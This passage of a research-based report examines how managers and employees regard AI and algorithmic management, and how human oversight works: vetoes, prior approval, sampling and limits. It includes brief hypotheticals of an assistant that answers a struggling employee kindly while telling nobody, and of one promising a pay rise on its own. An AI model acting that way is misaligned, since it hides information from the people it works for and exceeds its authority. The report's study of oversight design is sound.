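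The managers also described when and why they would not use the assistant. Two people who did not know the researchers' predictions classified the answers and found that 52.9% of the managers mentioned a need to show care for their staff, while 28.2% mentioned a need to keep control. One manager wrote that fragile situations need a direct human response "to show you are aware and care". The most common reasons for using the assistant were efficiency or convenience (48%) and its suitability for simple, routine tasks (27%).

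The second study varied these reasons to test whether they affect willingness. In it, 1,199 American adults, nearly all employed but not necessarily as managers, imagined running a marketing team of 20. They read an email that ChatGPT had written on the manager's behalf to an employee who felt overwhelmed. Some saw a warm message, and others saw one designed to be efficient and distant. Some learned that managers could write and change the assistant's rules, and others that managers could not fully control it.

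Participants would use the assistant 32% of the time with the warm message, compared with 22% with the distant one. Full control over the rules raised the figure from 24% to 29%. The effects were independent, so having control did not make up for a distant message. Both effects were modest, with tone accounting for about 3% of the variation in participants' answers and control for less than 1%.

The effect of care was about twice as large as that of control, but this doesn't prove that leaders value care twice as much. The researchers made one message noticeably cold and told participants it was meant to be distant, while they conveyed the difference in control through a more abstract description of settings. A more vivid loss of control, such as an assistant promising an employee a pay rise, might have had a larger effect.

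The third study tested whether leaders are reluctant to let anyone else speak for them, or AI in particular. It asked 302 managers about using an assistant for routine communication, such as schedule changes and project deadlines. Half were told the assistant was a person, and half that it was AI. Both descriptions said that the assistant knew the manager's calendar and that there was no risk of errors. Managers were less willing to use the AI, and their belief that it would show less care helped to explain why. Across the studies, control had a less consistent influence than care.

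In the fourth study, with the remaining 800 participants, managers chose how to collect feedback from employees. They were more reluctant to use AI for sensitive topics than for operational ones. This fits what managers wrote in the first study, and it is stronger evidence because the researchers measured a decision, while the other studies asked only about intentions.

These results matter for a veto because managers were still unwilling in the scenario with no errors. A veto can relieve a fear of mistakes or of losing control, since it can stop a wrong or offensive message, but it can't show an employee that the manager made an effort. If Anna writes that she is exhausted and an AI assistant sends a kind reply, she learns nothing from her manager's power to block it.

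A warm automatic reply made participants more willing to use the assistant, but an overwhelmed employee mainly needs less work. To reduce it, the manager has to know that the employee is struggling and change the roster. An assistant that replied kindly but told nobody would meet the expectation that leaders appear to care, while making it harder for them to help.

Leaders could use automated assistants for routine messages and have them pass anything sensitive to a person. But a routine conversation can become sensitive halfway through. An employee who asks to swap a shift may go on to say that a colleague is harassing her. A manager with a veto over outgoing messages could stop a bad reply, but only after seeing the conversation, so the assistant would need clear rules about when to bring in a person.

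### Finnish expectations for 2035

Senior executives may see automation differently from store managers, because they already lead largely through systems. Tuomi and Vuori call this "architectural leadership" in *Algorithmic management in the context of organizational leadership and expert work*. An executive influences how an organisation performs by designing its structures and processes, and may have no daily contact with most of its employees. In the clothing chain, the executive who sets the scheduling program to minimise wages per sale leads every store manager by making that choice. Automating rosters takes no task away from that executive and may extend their influence.

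Tuomi and Vuori asked how software would affect leadership by 2035 in "expert organisations", where the value of the work depends on employees' professional knowledge. They used the Delphi method, in which experts on a panel give opinions anonymously over several rounds and can read each other's arguments. The panel included managers, researchers, consultants and people from employers' organisations and trade unions. It had 34 members in the first round, 33 in the workshops that followed and 25 in the final round.

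One early question was whether AI should have a vote in executive teams or on boards. The panel rated this from −3 to +3, with a median of 0 for probability and −1 for desirability. However, the panel was deeply divided. Some members thought it likely and good, while others thought it likely and bad, unlikely and good, or unlikely and bad.

A vote would give AI formal authority, but often not much. On a board of six people and an AI, the AI's vote would decide a simple majority only when the people split three to three. An AI that had no vote but wrote the papers for every meeting could have more influence, because all six people would rely on its account of the facts. The panel's mild dislike of giving AI a vote therefore does not show how much influence its members would accept.

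The study ends with three possible futures, which Tuomi and Vuori expect to exist side by side:

- In the adverse future, leaders delegate too much to AI, nobody can follow how it reaches decisions, and it is unclear who is accountable.
- In the deliberative future, AI contributes to strategy while people keep the formal authority to decide.
- In the techno-optimistic future, AI takes a broader part in certain defined leadership tasks.

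The adverse and deliberative futures could have the same organisation chart, and in both an executive team might approve every strategy that an AI system helped to write. The team has real as well as formal authority only in the deliberative future, where its members understand a proposal well enough to reject it. An organisation could move from the deliberative future to the adverse one without changing any rules, if its leaders lost practice or took on more decisions than they could follow.

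In the techno-optimistic future, leaders would spend more of their time defining the tasks. *AI is Here to Stay*, a paper that explores leadership through scenarios, describes something similar for AI that acts as a delegated agent. People set the conditions it works within, and it then performs its tasks without instructions for each situation. To do this well, leaders need to know how their organisation works, turn that knowledge into clear instructions and examine the results critically. A store manager, for example, would spend less time correcting Thursday's roster and more time explaining to the program what makes a good roster.

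The Finnish panel thought AI was unlikely to completely replace human leadership in expert organisations by 2035. This is a weak forecast, because it would be correct even if an organisation had one human director and a hundred AI subordinates. The panel met in autumn 2025, according to Haaga-Helia, the university of applied sciences where Tuomi and Vuori work, so its members based their forecast on systems much weaker than those of late 2026. The project tested its conclusions in workshops at five companies in spring 2026, also before the year's later models were released.

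The panel's insistence on accountability and legal responsibility will probably hold up longer than its view of what AI can do. Those concerns appeared in all three futures, and they don't depend on the systems being weak. A company will still need someone to answer to a court or its shareholders even if AI writes better strategies than any director.

### What managers report from experience

Managers who use software to manage people are fairly positive about it. In the OECD survey, 60% of them said the tools had improved their own decisions, which they attributed to more information, faster decisions and more autonomy in deciding. The OECD brief names autonomy as one of the main causes but does not report how many managers mentioned it.

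More autonomy is surprising if automation takes decisions away from managers. One explanation is that a manager with good figures needs less help from other people. A store manager who can see the sales forecast and wage costs may be able to approve an extra shift without ringing head office. In that case, the software has moved authority from head office to the manager, although head office can probably see the same figures and may intervene more often.

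Nearly two-thirds of the managers also reported at least one problem with the tools. Accountability was unclear to 28%, 27% said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 27% thought the software did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. These answers don't contradict the managers' good opinion of the tools, because a manager can have more freedom to decide and be less certain about who will take the blame. The favourable and unfavourable answers may also come partly from different managers.

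Leaders' belief that decisions have improved is not strong evidence that they have. Senior executives in Keding and Meissner's experiment rated a decision more highly when AI had advised on it, although they had not seen the outcome. Managers in the OECD survey also disagreed about whether the tools made decisions less biased, which their firms could in principle measure. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

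In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said their job now required more analytical skill, such as interpreting data, and only 3% said it required less. A smaller share, 32%, reported a greater need for social skills such as empathy and resolving conflicts. These results also complicate the idea that software will handle the numbers and leave managers to look after people. The leaders in the experiments by Raveendhran and colleagues wanted to keep the caring part of their role, but the software may leave them with more data to interpret and no extra time for staff.

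These findings don't show that leaders worry about automation only until they try it. The OECD survey includes very simple tools, and the managers often still make the decision. The German interviews and the American experiments concern systems that would speak to employees or lead them. A manager who has used an electronic time clock has learned little about working with an automated co-leader. The survey may also miss managers who had bad experiences, because firms can stop using a tool that their managers dislike.

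Research suggests that the effect of automation on middle managers' roles depends on which task the software takes over. In *Opportunity or Threat?*, Van Doorn, Georgakakis and colleagues (2023) surveyed firms in Germany, Switzerland and Austria at four points in time. They measured how involved financial controllers, the middle managers who prepare reports and budgets, were in their company's strategy.

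Automating reports gave controllers more time and involved them more in strategy, according to a summary by the Journal of Management Studies. Automating budgets partly displaced them and gave them fewer chances to influence strategy. IMD explains that reporting mostly follows rules, whereas a budget calls for judgement about an uncertain future and an understanding of what senior leaders want.

A controller who draws up the budget has to talk to every department, and learns which ones are in trouble. If software draws up the budget and the controller can only accept or reject it, the controller keeps an important formal power but loses the conversations that made their opinion worth hearing. A store manager may likewise find that drawing up rosters was how they learned who was studying for exams and who wanted more hours. The manager could replace those conversations with others, but would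 have to make time for them.

Among controllers whose work was mainly reporting, those who had been in their position longer had more difficulty influencing strategy as automation increased. They may have built their standing on knowing the reporting system better than anyone else, which matters less once software produces the reports.

The effect can also change over time. *Leading GenAI-Equipped teams* (Ergün, Baer and Plattfaut, 2026) studied a large insurance company whose staff use generative AI. At first, leaders met much the same problems as with any new technology. Later, as the content and organisation of the work changed, they had to change their role, leadership style and skills significantly. The study covers only one company, but its findings are a reason to distrust surveys taken a few months after a system arrives, when managers are still learning to use it and their own jobs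 have hardly changed.

### Loan staff who could not overrule the system

Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied loan consultants at a financial company where an AI system had taken over loan decisions. The consultants still dealt with customers but could not change the system's decisions.

The researchers studied the consultants' professional role identity, meaning how people define themselves through their work. For experienced consultants, judging whether a customer could afford a loan had been a large part of being an expert. Once the system made that judgement, their expertise counted for less, which could threaten their role. Less experienced staff could gain from the change, because they could now handle loans without having learned to assess them.

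Loan consultants are not leaders, and a lending decision affects a customer they may never see again. But the consultants were still in the room when the customer heard the decision. Leaders who are asked to imagine automation can easily overlook this, because they usually picture the system doing a task and themselves doing something else.

If the system was right about most loans, a consultant with a veto would have approved nearly all of its decisions, and the daily work would have looked much the same. But the consultant could have truthfully told a customer, "I looked at this and I agree with it." To say that, the consultant would have had to assess the loan, and a consultant who had stopped assessing loans might soon lose the ability.

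A store manager without a veto would be in a harder position than the consultants, because the manager and the staff have to keep working together. If the program cut Anna's hours, she would ask the manager why. The manager could read out the program's explanation and apologise, but could not offer to reconsider the decision.

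## How do employees see a boss whose decisions are automated?

Employees usually trust a human boss more than an automated one and think human decisions about them are fairer, although the difference is often small. They see a human boss who works with AI more favourably than full automation, but not always as favourably as a human boss who decides without it. Most of the evidence comes from people who read a short description of an imaginary workplace, and very little of it concerns a manager who can only block the system's decisions.

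### Impartial but inconsiderate

Höddinghaus, Sondern and Hertel (2020), in *The automation of leadership functions*, asked 333 workers to imagine that either a person or a computer made decisions about discipline or mentoring at their workplace. The workers rated the computer higher on integrity and transparency, and the person higher on adaptability and benevolence (concern for the employee's interests). They saw no difference between the two in the ability to process data. Ratings were similar for discipline and mentoring, although mentoring would seem to need more kindness.

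Both judgements make sense if people assume that software uses only a few facts about them. An impartial boss ignores things that should not count, such as who they have lunch with, and a considerate boss takes account of things that should, such as an employee's sick father. A scheduling program that uses only Anna's availability and sales record cannot favour the boss's friends, but it also cannot make allowances if her father is sick.

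*Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) lists six standards that the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1980 for judging whether a procedure is fair: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias and correctability. Software has an obvious advantage on consistency and a plausible one on suppression of bias. Employees' doubts are mostly about accuracy, because they suspect that the program lacks some of the relevant information.

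Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, call this suspicion "algorithmic reductionism". They argue that people expect an algorithm to leave out qualities that are hard to count, and to misread the rest because it lacks that context. In their first experiment, 199 online participants read that a company had promoted or laid off half its workforce. They rated the fairness of the process on a seven-point scale, giving it 4.9 if managers had chosen the people and 4.2 if an algorithm had. They thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did (7.5 against 6.0 on average) but paid less attention to leadership skills, attitude and potential.

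The difference was much smaller among 1,654 employees of a large private university, who had more reason to care because they knew that some changes were coming. Newman and colleagues told them about a new process for deciding pay, promotions and layoffs. The employees rated its fairness 3.52 if a human resources team would run it and 3.35 if an algorithm would. They also said they would feel slightly less committed to the university under the algorithm. The criteria made more difference than who ran the process. The average fairness rating was 3.58 when the description mentioned leadership, attitudes and potential, and 3.30 when it mentioned profitability, hours and completed projects. An employer could therefore gain more by widening the criteria than by putting people in charge of a narrow process.

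But giving the software more information may not remove the suspicion. In another experiment, Newman and colleagues described to students a performance review that included a video in which employees explained their year and put their figures in context. The students still thought the review less fair when an algorithm assessed the video than when a manager did (3.87 against 4.35), and they were more likely to feel that it would reduce them to a number. These experiments predate ChatGPT, and an employee who has discussed the year's problems at length with a language model might feel differently, or might feel that nobody was listening.

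### Does a person in charge restore what automation loses?

Two experiments in *Understanding the Nuances of How Followers Perceive AI Leadership* (Gordon, 2026), a doctoral dissertation in psychology, compared a human boss, an AI boss and a human boss who uses AI. 281 students in the first experiment and another 420 in the second imagined having a junior job at a marketing company. Their director was a person called Sam, an AI system called Bot, or Sam with Bot's help. In some versions, emails from the director and a colleague showed that the director explained decisions. In others, the director gave little explanation or information.

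The students rated how far they trusted the director and how satisfied they would be. They also judged how well the director would handle a colleague who had taken credit for somebody else's idea, and a data breach that had exposed confidential product details. The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Human | Human using AI | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: trust | 5.00 | 4.66 | 4.33 |
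| First experiment: handling the dispute | 5.02 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Second experiment: handling the dispute | 4.46 | 4.12 | 3.90 |
| Second experiment: handling the data breach | 4.60 | 4.13 | 4.49 |

In the first experiment, a human using AI restored about half of the trust that full automation lost. But colleagues in the descriptions called Sam "attentive and supportive" and Bot "focused and efficient", which favoured Sam. The second experiment dropped these descriptions and gave only the type of leader, and the differences in trust were no longer statistically significant.

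In both experiments, students expected to be more satisfied under the human director than under the AI. The human using AI came in between and was not clearly different from either. In the second experiment, students thought the human using AI would handle the data breach worse than either the human or the AI alone. Gordon suggests that they could not tell whose judgement they would be getting. Many of them also seem to have misidentified their director's type when asked, which would have blurred all the comparisons in that experiment.

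Explanations had a much larger effect than the type of leader. In the second experiment, trust averaged 4.92 for directors who explained their decisions and 3.32 for those who did not. Gordon had expected explanations to help the AI most, since people find its reasoning hardest to guess, but they helped it least. Her averages imply that the human director scored about one point higher than the AI on satisfaction when both explained, but no higher when neither did. The directors who did not explain were also less open to feedback, so the students may have been reacting to a bad boss in general. Still, keeping a manager in charge to please the staff probably won't work if the manager never explains decisions to them.

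Sam, who makes the decisions using Bot's analysis, also has much more power than a manager with a veto. Another experiment by Newman and colleagues comes closest to testing a veto. In it, 189 people judged four ways of setting annual bonuses: by an algorithm alone, by an algorithm whose figures the human resources team could change by up to 10%, by the team alone, and by the team with the option of consulting an algorithm. Participants thought the two processes led by the algorithm were less fair than the two led by people.

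When Dietvorst and colleagues let people adjust a model's forecasts slightly, many more chose to use the model. But those people were making the adjustments themselves, and an employee whose bonus depends on an algorithm gains nothing obvious from someone else's right to change it by 10%. The bonus experiment doesn't prove that this right was worthless to employees, because its main test pooled the two algorithm-led processes and compared them with the two human-led ones. A full veto, which nobody in the experiment had, might reassure people more because it could stop an outrageous decision altogether.

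### How much say employees would give to AI

*Human–Algorithm Collaboration Works Best if Humans Lead (Because it is Fair!)* (De Cremer and McGuire, 2022) reports two experiments, with 237 and 684 participants. Participants thought it unfair for the algorithm to lead a joint decision and gave up substantial sums to prevent it. This is better evidence than a rating on a scale, which costs participants nothing. But they did not want to exclude the algorithm, and seemed to prefer that the human have about 60% of the say and the algorithm 40%.

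A much larger survey had similar results. In *A survey of over 17,000 people indicates only half of us are…*, Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues report answers collected in 17 countries just before the release of ChatGPT. When asked how managers and AI should share managerial decisions, people most often supported giving the human 75% and the AI 25%, or an even split. Most preferred some AI involvement to a manager deciding alone.

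These shares are close to the 70% human share that managers favoured in the studies by Haesevoets and colleagues, and it is just as unclear what a percentage of a decision means. Staff and managers differ more in how comfortable they are with AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that managers trust and support AI at work more than other employees do, and warn that this could cause tension because managers usually drive its adoption. People were also less comfortable with AI in human resources, performance management and monitoring than with AI that helped them do their jobs. Employees may therefore accept an even split for allocating a budget but not for an appraisal.

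The survey's latest wave, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, asked about managers and AI again, so it can show how opinion has changed since ChatGPT. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the report on that wave, found that 72% of people accepted the use of AI but 54% were wary of trusting it. In advanced economies 39% trusted it, compared with 57% in emerging economies. These figures concern AI in general, but a company with branches in several countries should still expect reactions to the same automated boss to differ from country to country.

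### Thin evidence on well-being and compliance

Good news may please employees less when it comes from an automated boss. In *Less human, less positive?*, Lochner, Schmoll and Kaiser asked 153 German workers to imagine that they had spent a year on a project and that their leader had decided whether it would continue. The leader was a person, an AI system or the two together. When the project was allowed to continue, positive feelings averaged 3.93 out of 5 with a human leader, 3.64 with the two together and 3.00 with AI alone. Involving a human here closed about two-thirds of the gap between the AI and the human leader.

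When the leader cancelled the project, positive feelings were low in every version (between 2.02 and 2.37). The type of leader had no significant effect on negative feelings such as fear or anger. Lochner and colleagues predicted that good news would weaken the effect of AI and report that it did, but their averages show the opposite.

The researchers also suggest that AI may be better suited to delivering bad news, though they want confirmation from real workplaces. Handing this task to AI would be a poor use of the finding. The advantage for AI was small, and an employee who has just lost a project is likely to have questions and objections. A manager who leaves the conversation to software also misses a chance to find out if the decision was wrong.

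The experiment measured people's feelings right after they read a paragraph, so it can't show whether people who work under an automated boss for a year become bored, anxious or ill. Few studies have looked at even the immediate effect on real work. One exception, cited by Lochner and colleagues, is a 2021 study by Tong and colleagues. In that study, employees who learned that their feedback came from AI performed 5.4% worse than those who believed it came from human managers.

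There is even less evidence on whether employees obey automated leaders. *When Do Employees Follow AI Leaders?* (Juenke, Petri and colleagues, 2025) describes three planned experiments but reports no results. The experiments would compare human and AI leaders who give instructions by text and through avatars, then test whether people comply more when an avatar looks experienced or formal. The proposed explanations are social presence (the feeling of dealing with somebody) and legitimacy. Trust ratings are a poor substitute for data on compliance, because an employee who distrusts a boss may still obey to keep the job.

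### ClueBot and the right to contest

Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia written by volunteers, is a rare case in which people objected to a real automated decision-maker and changed it. In 2010 it introduced ClueBot, a program that removed edits it classed as vandalism, such as spam or profanity, without human approval. At the time it caught about 70% of vandalism. That figure doesn't measure how many good edits the program removed by mistake, which would matter most to an honest contributor.

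Nadine Ostern, Jason Thatcher and colleagues analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia leaders while ClueBot was going through approval. Their study appeared in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026, and University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* summarises it. Contributors could not change ClueBot themselves, but they could complain to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do. The committee went back to the developers, who refined the program's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its judgements. Error rates fell over time.

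What the contributors gained was a right to contest, which differs from a manager's veto in several ways.

| | Manager's veto | Employee's right to contest |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The manager, after noticing a problem | The employee |
| What that person knows best | The shop and the rest of the staff | Their own circumstances |
| When it usually applies | Before the decision takes effect | Afterwards |
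| Whom it tends to miss | Employees whose problem the manager can't see | Employees who don't know they can object, or don't dare to |

If Anna has no childcare for a Saturday shift, her manager may see nothing wrong with the roster, so the manager's veto doesn't help her. Anna can contest the shift and explain the problem, but she still needs someone with the power to change the roster. A new employee who is afraid to complain may depend entirely on the manager noticing the problem.

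Anna could also contest the rule instead of the shift. If the program doesn't account for childcare, changing it would help everyone in her position, whereas an appeal would only free one Saturday for her. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* connects both kinds of challenge with correctability, the last of Leventhal's standards. Individuals need a way to get wrong data about themselves replaced, and audit committees need the power to demand changes to an algorithm after its launch, but a manager's veto provides neither.

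Companies can't simply copy Wikipedia. Its contributors argued in public, and as volunteers they could quit without losing income, whereas an employee who challenges a roster may worry about next month's hours. It's also unclear how much the objections contributed to the fall in ClueBot's error rate, because developers might have improved the program anyway. The case shows most clearly that objections had an effect because they reached people who could change the program. In a shop chain that buys its software from a supplier, even the head of human resources may be unable to change it.

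### A veto that nobody uses

No experiment described here asked employees like Anna whether it would reassure them to know that their manager can block any roster, if the manager never has. In the 17-country survey, an average of 97% of people said that each of a list of safeguards, including monitoring a system for accuracy, mattered for their trust in AI. But such statements are easy to agree with, and the bonus experiment suggests that a small human power over an algorithm's decision may not impress the people affected.

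Whether she should feel reassured depends on why the manager never uses the veto. The program may make few mistakes, or the manager may not be reading the rosters. Anna can't easily tell which. Suppose that 2% of rosters are bad and that a careful manager catches half of the bad ones and never blocks a good one. The chance that this manager goes 50 weeks without a veto is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

A manager who never reads the rosters will go 50 weeks without a veto, but a careful manager may too if few rosters are bad. A year without vetoes in one shop is therefore only weak evidence of neglect. It would be strong evidence if 20% of weekly rosters were bad and a careful manager vetoed half of those, because that manager's chance of going 50 weeks without a veto would be 0.90⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

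Head office can learn more by combining the shops' records. In a chain of thirty shops, careful managers would be expected to block about fifteen of the year's 1,500 rosters, even if only 2% were bad. If they blocked none, almost certainly either the program is much better than everyone thinks or hardly anyone is checking it. Staff representatives could ask for the total without seeing any individual's case.

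They should also ask how many decisions employees contested successfully. If managers blocked no rosters but employees got forty changed, the program was making mistakes that the managers missed. This number would be less informative if the unused veto reassured staff that the manager had already checked everything, because they would have less reason to object to decisions that the veto should have stopped.

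## What does a veto cost, and which decisions should have one?

A veto takes up reviewers' time, delays decisions, blocks some good ones and makes treatment less consistent. These drawbacks grow with the number of decisions people review, while most of the benefit often comes from a small share of them. An organisation therefore usually does best to keep human review for decisions that are likely to be wrong, that do serious harm or that nobody can undo, and to control the rest by other means.

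### Ten thousand payments a week

Suppose a program pays 10,000 supplier invoices a week, and 2% of the payments are bad because the supplier has billed twice or never delivered the goods. A bad payment costs the company €500. Blocking a good one costs €100 in late fees and annoyed suppliers. Reviewing a payment takes three minutes and costs €2.

The company could review every payment, or have software flag the most suspicious tenth and review only those. Suppose the flagged tenth contains 70% of the bad payments. Also assume that reviewers catch 60% of the bad payments they see when they review everything, but 80% when they review only the flagged tenth, because they tire less. In either case, they wrongly block 2% of the good payments they review.

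| | Review everything | Review the flagged tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Payments reviewed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad payments among them | 200 | 140 |
| Bad payments blocked | 120 | 112 |
| Loss prevented, at €500 each | €60,000 | €56,000 |
| Good payments wrongly blocked | 196 | 17.2 |
| Cost of these, at €100 each | €19,600 | €1,720 |
| Cost of reviewing, at €2 each | €20,000 | €2,000 |
| Reviewers' time | 500 hours | 50 hours |
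| Net gain | €20,400 | €52,280 |

Reviewing everything stops eight more bad payments, but the company gains less from it. The extra reviewing costs €18,000, and the additional good payments it wrongly blocks cost almost as much. If a bad payment cost more than about €4,485 instead of €500, the company should review everything.

The result also depends on the quality of the flags. If the flagged tenth contains a share q of the bad payments, reviewers see 200q bad payments and 1,000 − 200q good ones. The net gain in euros is

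80,400q − 4,000

| Share of bad payments in the flagged tenth | Net gain |
|---|---|
| 70% | €52,280 |
| 50% | €36,200 |
| 30% | €20,120 |
| 10% (no better than chance) | €4,040 |

Reviewing everything is better if the flagged tenth contains less than about 30% of the bad payments. That threshold would rise to about 40% if reviewers of the flagged payments caught only 60% of the bad ones, like the other reviewers.

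Software can sometimes sort decisions this way, as Zalando's forecasts did when they identified the overrides most likely to lose money. But to judge how well its flags work, the company also has to check some of the 9,000 unflagged payments. In a random sample of 900 of these, careful auditors would expect to find about 6 bad payments if the flags catch 70% of all bad payments, and about 14 if they catch only 30%. At the ordinary rate, this check costs €1,800 a week.

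The table leaves out the cost of delay. Reviewing 10,000 payments takes about 14 people working 35 hours a week, and payments wait if anyone is ill. If waiting costs slightly more than €2 per payment, the company gains nothing by reviewing everything. If it reviews just the flagged tenth, the same cost per payment would reduce its net gain by only about €2,000.

The harm from inconsistency between reviewers is harder to measure. If half the reviewers wrongly block 1% of good payments and the other half block 3%, the total is the same as if they all blocked 2%, but some suppliers are three times as likely as others to have an honest invoice stopped. This may not matter much for invoices, but it can be seriously unfair in appraisals or dismissals.

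### When a warning creates more work

Flags can also make each reviewer work harder. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models a person who decides how much attention to give a case when attention takes effort. A machine supplies accurate but sometimes incomplete information, which the person can absorb without effort. In the model, this information always makes the person's decisions more accurate overall, but it can increase certain kinds of error, such as false alarms. It can also lead the person to put in more effort when they are most stretched, for example by a deadline or by several tasks at once.

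The invoice example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a thorough check always reveals whether a payment is bad but takes €20 worth of effort. Without flags, a check has a 2% chance of saving €500, so it is worth €10 on average, and a busy reviewer lets everything through unread. In the flagged tenth, 14% of payments are bad, so a check is worth €70 on average, and the reviewer now has a thousand checks to do instead of none. If the checks are imperfect, the reviewer will also block some good payments, which never happened when nobody was reading them.

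A company that buys flagging software to save its reviewers' time may therefore need more of their time, and may be right to pay for it. But the better accuracy that the model predicts depends on the machine's information being correct. The radiologists who saw deliberately wrong suggestions rated far fewer mammograms correctly.

### Should the system wait for the person?

Most experiments that compare prior approval with veto by exception involve simulated aircraft. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell describe one in which 12 people each supervised four simulated drones that had to hit targets on a schedule. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Headquarters sometimes sent a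 message cancelling a target, and an operator who missed it could let a drone destroy that target anyway.

The four groups did about equally well in a quiet session, but in a busy one the group that got scheduling suggestions from the computer did worst. Cummings and Mitchell treat this group as the closest to prior approval. Its result is weak evidence about approval itself, though, because the computer highlighted busy periods far ahead and the operators wasted their time trying to rearrange the whole schedule.

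In the fuller report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), drones spent the least time waiting for a decision under veto by exception. But operators wrongly destroyed targets more often under veto by exception than at the two middle levels. They made eight such errors across all the groups, seven of them in the busy session. With three people per group, the difference between levels could easily be chance.

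Cummings and Mitchell see signs of automation bias and advise against veto by exception where a wrong action would have very serious consequences. Automation bias is a doubtful explanation, because the people who fired every weapon by hand also hit more wrong targets than the groups in between. The advice is still sensible, since nobody can call back a weapon once the 30 seconds have passed.

Operators under veto by exception correctly cancelled an action 13 times, but they pressed the veto button for only five of these. The other eight times, they removed the target from the drone's plan, although this took more steps. They also answered messages no faster than people doing everything by hand. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that keeping up with actions they weren't carrying out took operators extra mental effort. A veto by exception can thus relieve people of tasks without freeing much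 of their attention.

Other experiments have not settled which arrangement is better. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, cite a study by Ruff and colleagues in which approval worked better than both manual control and veto by exception. According to Cummings and Mitchell, a later study by Ruff's group found no difference.

The display may matter as much as the arrangement. Porat and colleagues first had five experienced operators compare each drone's readings with a paper checklist. This took five minutes per drone, and the operators noticed most faults late. The researchers then showed all the drones on one screen and marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault. A check now took two minutes, and operators spotted most faults within about five seconds. They were no slower with ten drones than with five. Across the studies, an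 experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones but control only three.

With a veto by exception, it is hard to decide when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) gave air traffic controllers, pilots and flight dispatchers a set of invented incidents under proposed rules that would let aircraft choose their own routes, with controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. If controllers stepped in early, they had little evidence to justify disrupting traffic. If they waited, they had to take over when the situation was already getting worse. Automatic warnings didn't solve this, because designers typically set them to go off too early or too late.

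Dekker and Woods also distinguish an anomaly in the process from an exception, which they define as a case that others are not handling well. If a shop's scheduling program leaves Saturday short of staff, that is an anomaly. The manager has a reason to step in only if the program won't find someone in time, and the manager can't tell from the roster alone whether it will.

A person who decides to step in must also find a control that works. Olson (2001) reports in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that as cockpits became more automated, pilots made fewer wrong inputs but more often failed to act when they should have. In 1994, a co-pilot landing an Airbus at Nagoya accidentally switched on a mode that made the autopilot try to climb. The pilots pushed against it with the controls, but on that aircraft this did not override the autopilot. They could have switched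 it off, but they never worked out what it was doing. The aircraft stalled and 264 people died.

### Matching the arrangement to the decision

Prior approval and veto by exception both require someone to watch individual decisions as they happen. With sampling, a person examines a random selection of decisions afterwards. With automatic limits, people set a range beforehand and software refuses any decision outside it, such as a price change of more than 20%. The table shows which conditions suit each arrangement.

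| | Prior approval | Veto by exception | Sampling | Automatic limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | High enough to justify a review every time | Moderate, or high if waiting is dangerous | Low for each decision | Any, if a rule can cap the loss |
| Reversibility | Matters most when nobody can undo the decision | Someone can still stop or undo it | The organisation can correct it or pay compensation | Useful even when nobody can undo it |
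| Speed | Hours or days to spare | Enough time to notice and act | Any | Any |
| Novelty | Copes with new kinds of case if the reviewer knows more than the system | Weak unless something draws attention to the case | Finds new kinds of error, but late | Stops only what somebody foresaw |

In the clothing shop, a dismissal needs prior approval. The weekly roster can go out unless the manager objects, provided the manager has two days to review it. When two employees agree to swap shifts, the program can make the change at once, and the manager can review a few swaps each month. Minimum rest between shifts needs a fixed limit so that a busy manager can't forget it.

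Whether a decision should wait for a person's approval depends on which mistake is worse, acting without a person or doing nothing until one arrives. Acting first is sometimes better even when the stakes are high. If a supermarket's program flags a batch of baby food as contaminated, it should immediately stop the tills from selling it and let a manager reverse the block in the morning. Waiting overnight for approval could injure somebody, while a false alarm would lose the supermarket a few sales.

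A decision's novelty changes over time. A chain that opens its first airport branch has no record of how well its scheduling program handles flight delays, so it might require the manager's approval for the first three months. It could then move to veto by exception if the manager has found few errors, and return to approval when the airport opens a new terminal.

### Where software developers draw the line

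Software developers in one survey mostly wanted to keep approval for themselves. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models sorted 1,535 free-text responses by the highest level of AI autonomy the developer would accept, and two researchers who recoded a sample agreed closely with the result.

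The scale has five levels: no AI, suggestions only, prior approval, veto by exception and full automation. The highest level accepted was prior approval or lower in 74% of the responses, veto by exception in 10% and full automation in 16%.

Fewer responses fell at the veto level than at full automation. Developers who are ready to give up sign-off may mostly prefer not to monitor the AI either, though nobody asked them to choose from the five levels. A developer who wrote that AI should "handle" the tests might still want to be able to stop it.

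The developers' answers partly fit the table above. They typically limited AI to suggestions in design and planning, where one warned that a misjudgement "can derail entire projects". They accepted more autonomy in testing and security work than in writing code, perhaps because checking is already part of those tasks. Many also reserved mentoring for people, more because of relationships than the risk of error.

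Workload affected the answers too. The odds of giving up sign-off were 20% higher for each standard deviation increase in how demanding a task was. One developer who accepted full automation wrote that "there is simply too much work to do". The odds were 22% lower for each standard deviation increase in how much developers identified with a task. Together, the measured factors explained only about 7% of the variation in who gave up sign-off, and the respondents all worked for a single company that sells AI tools.

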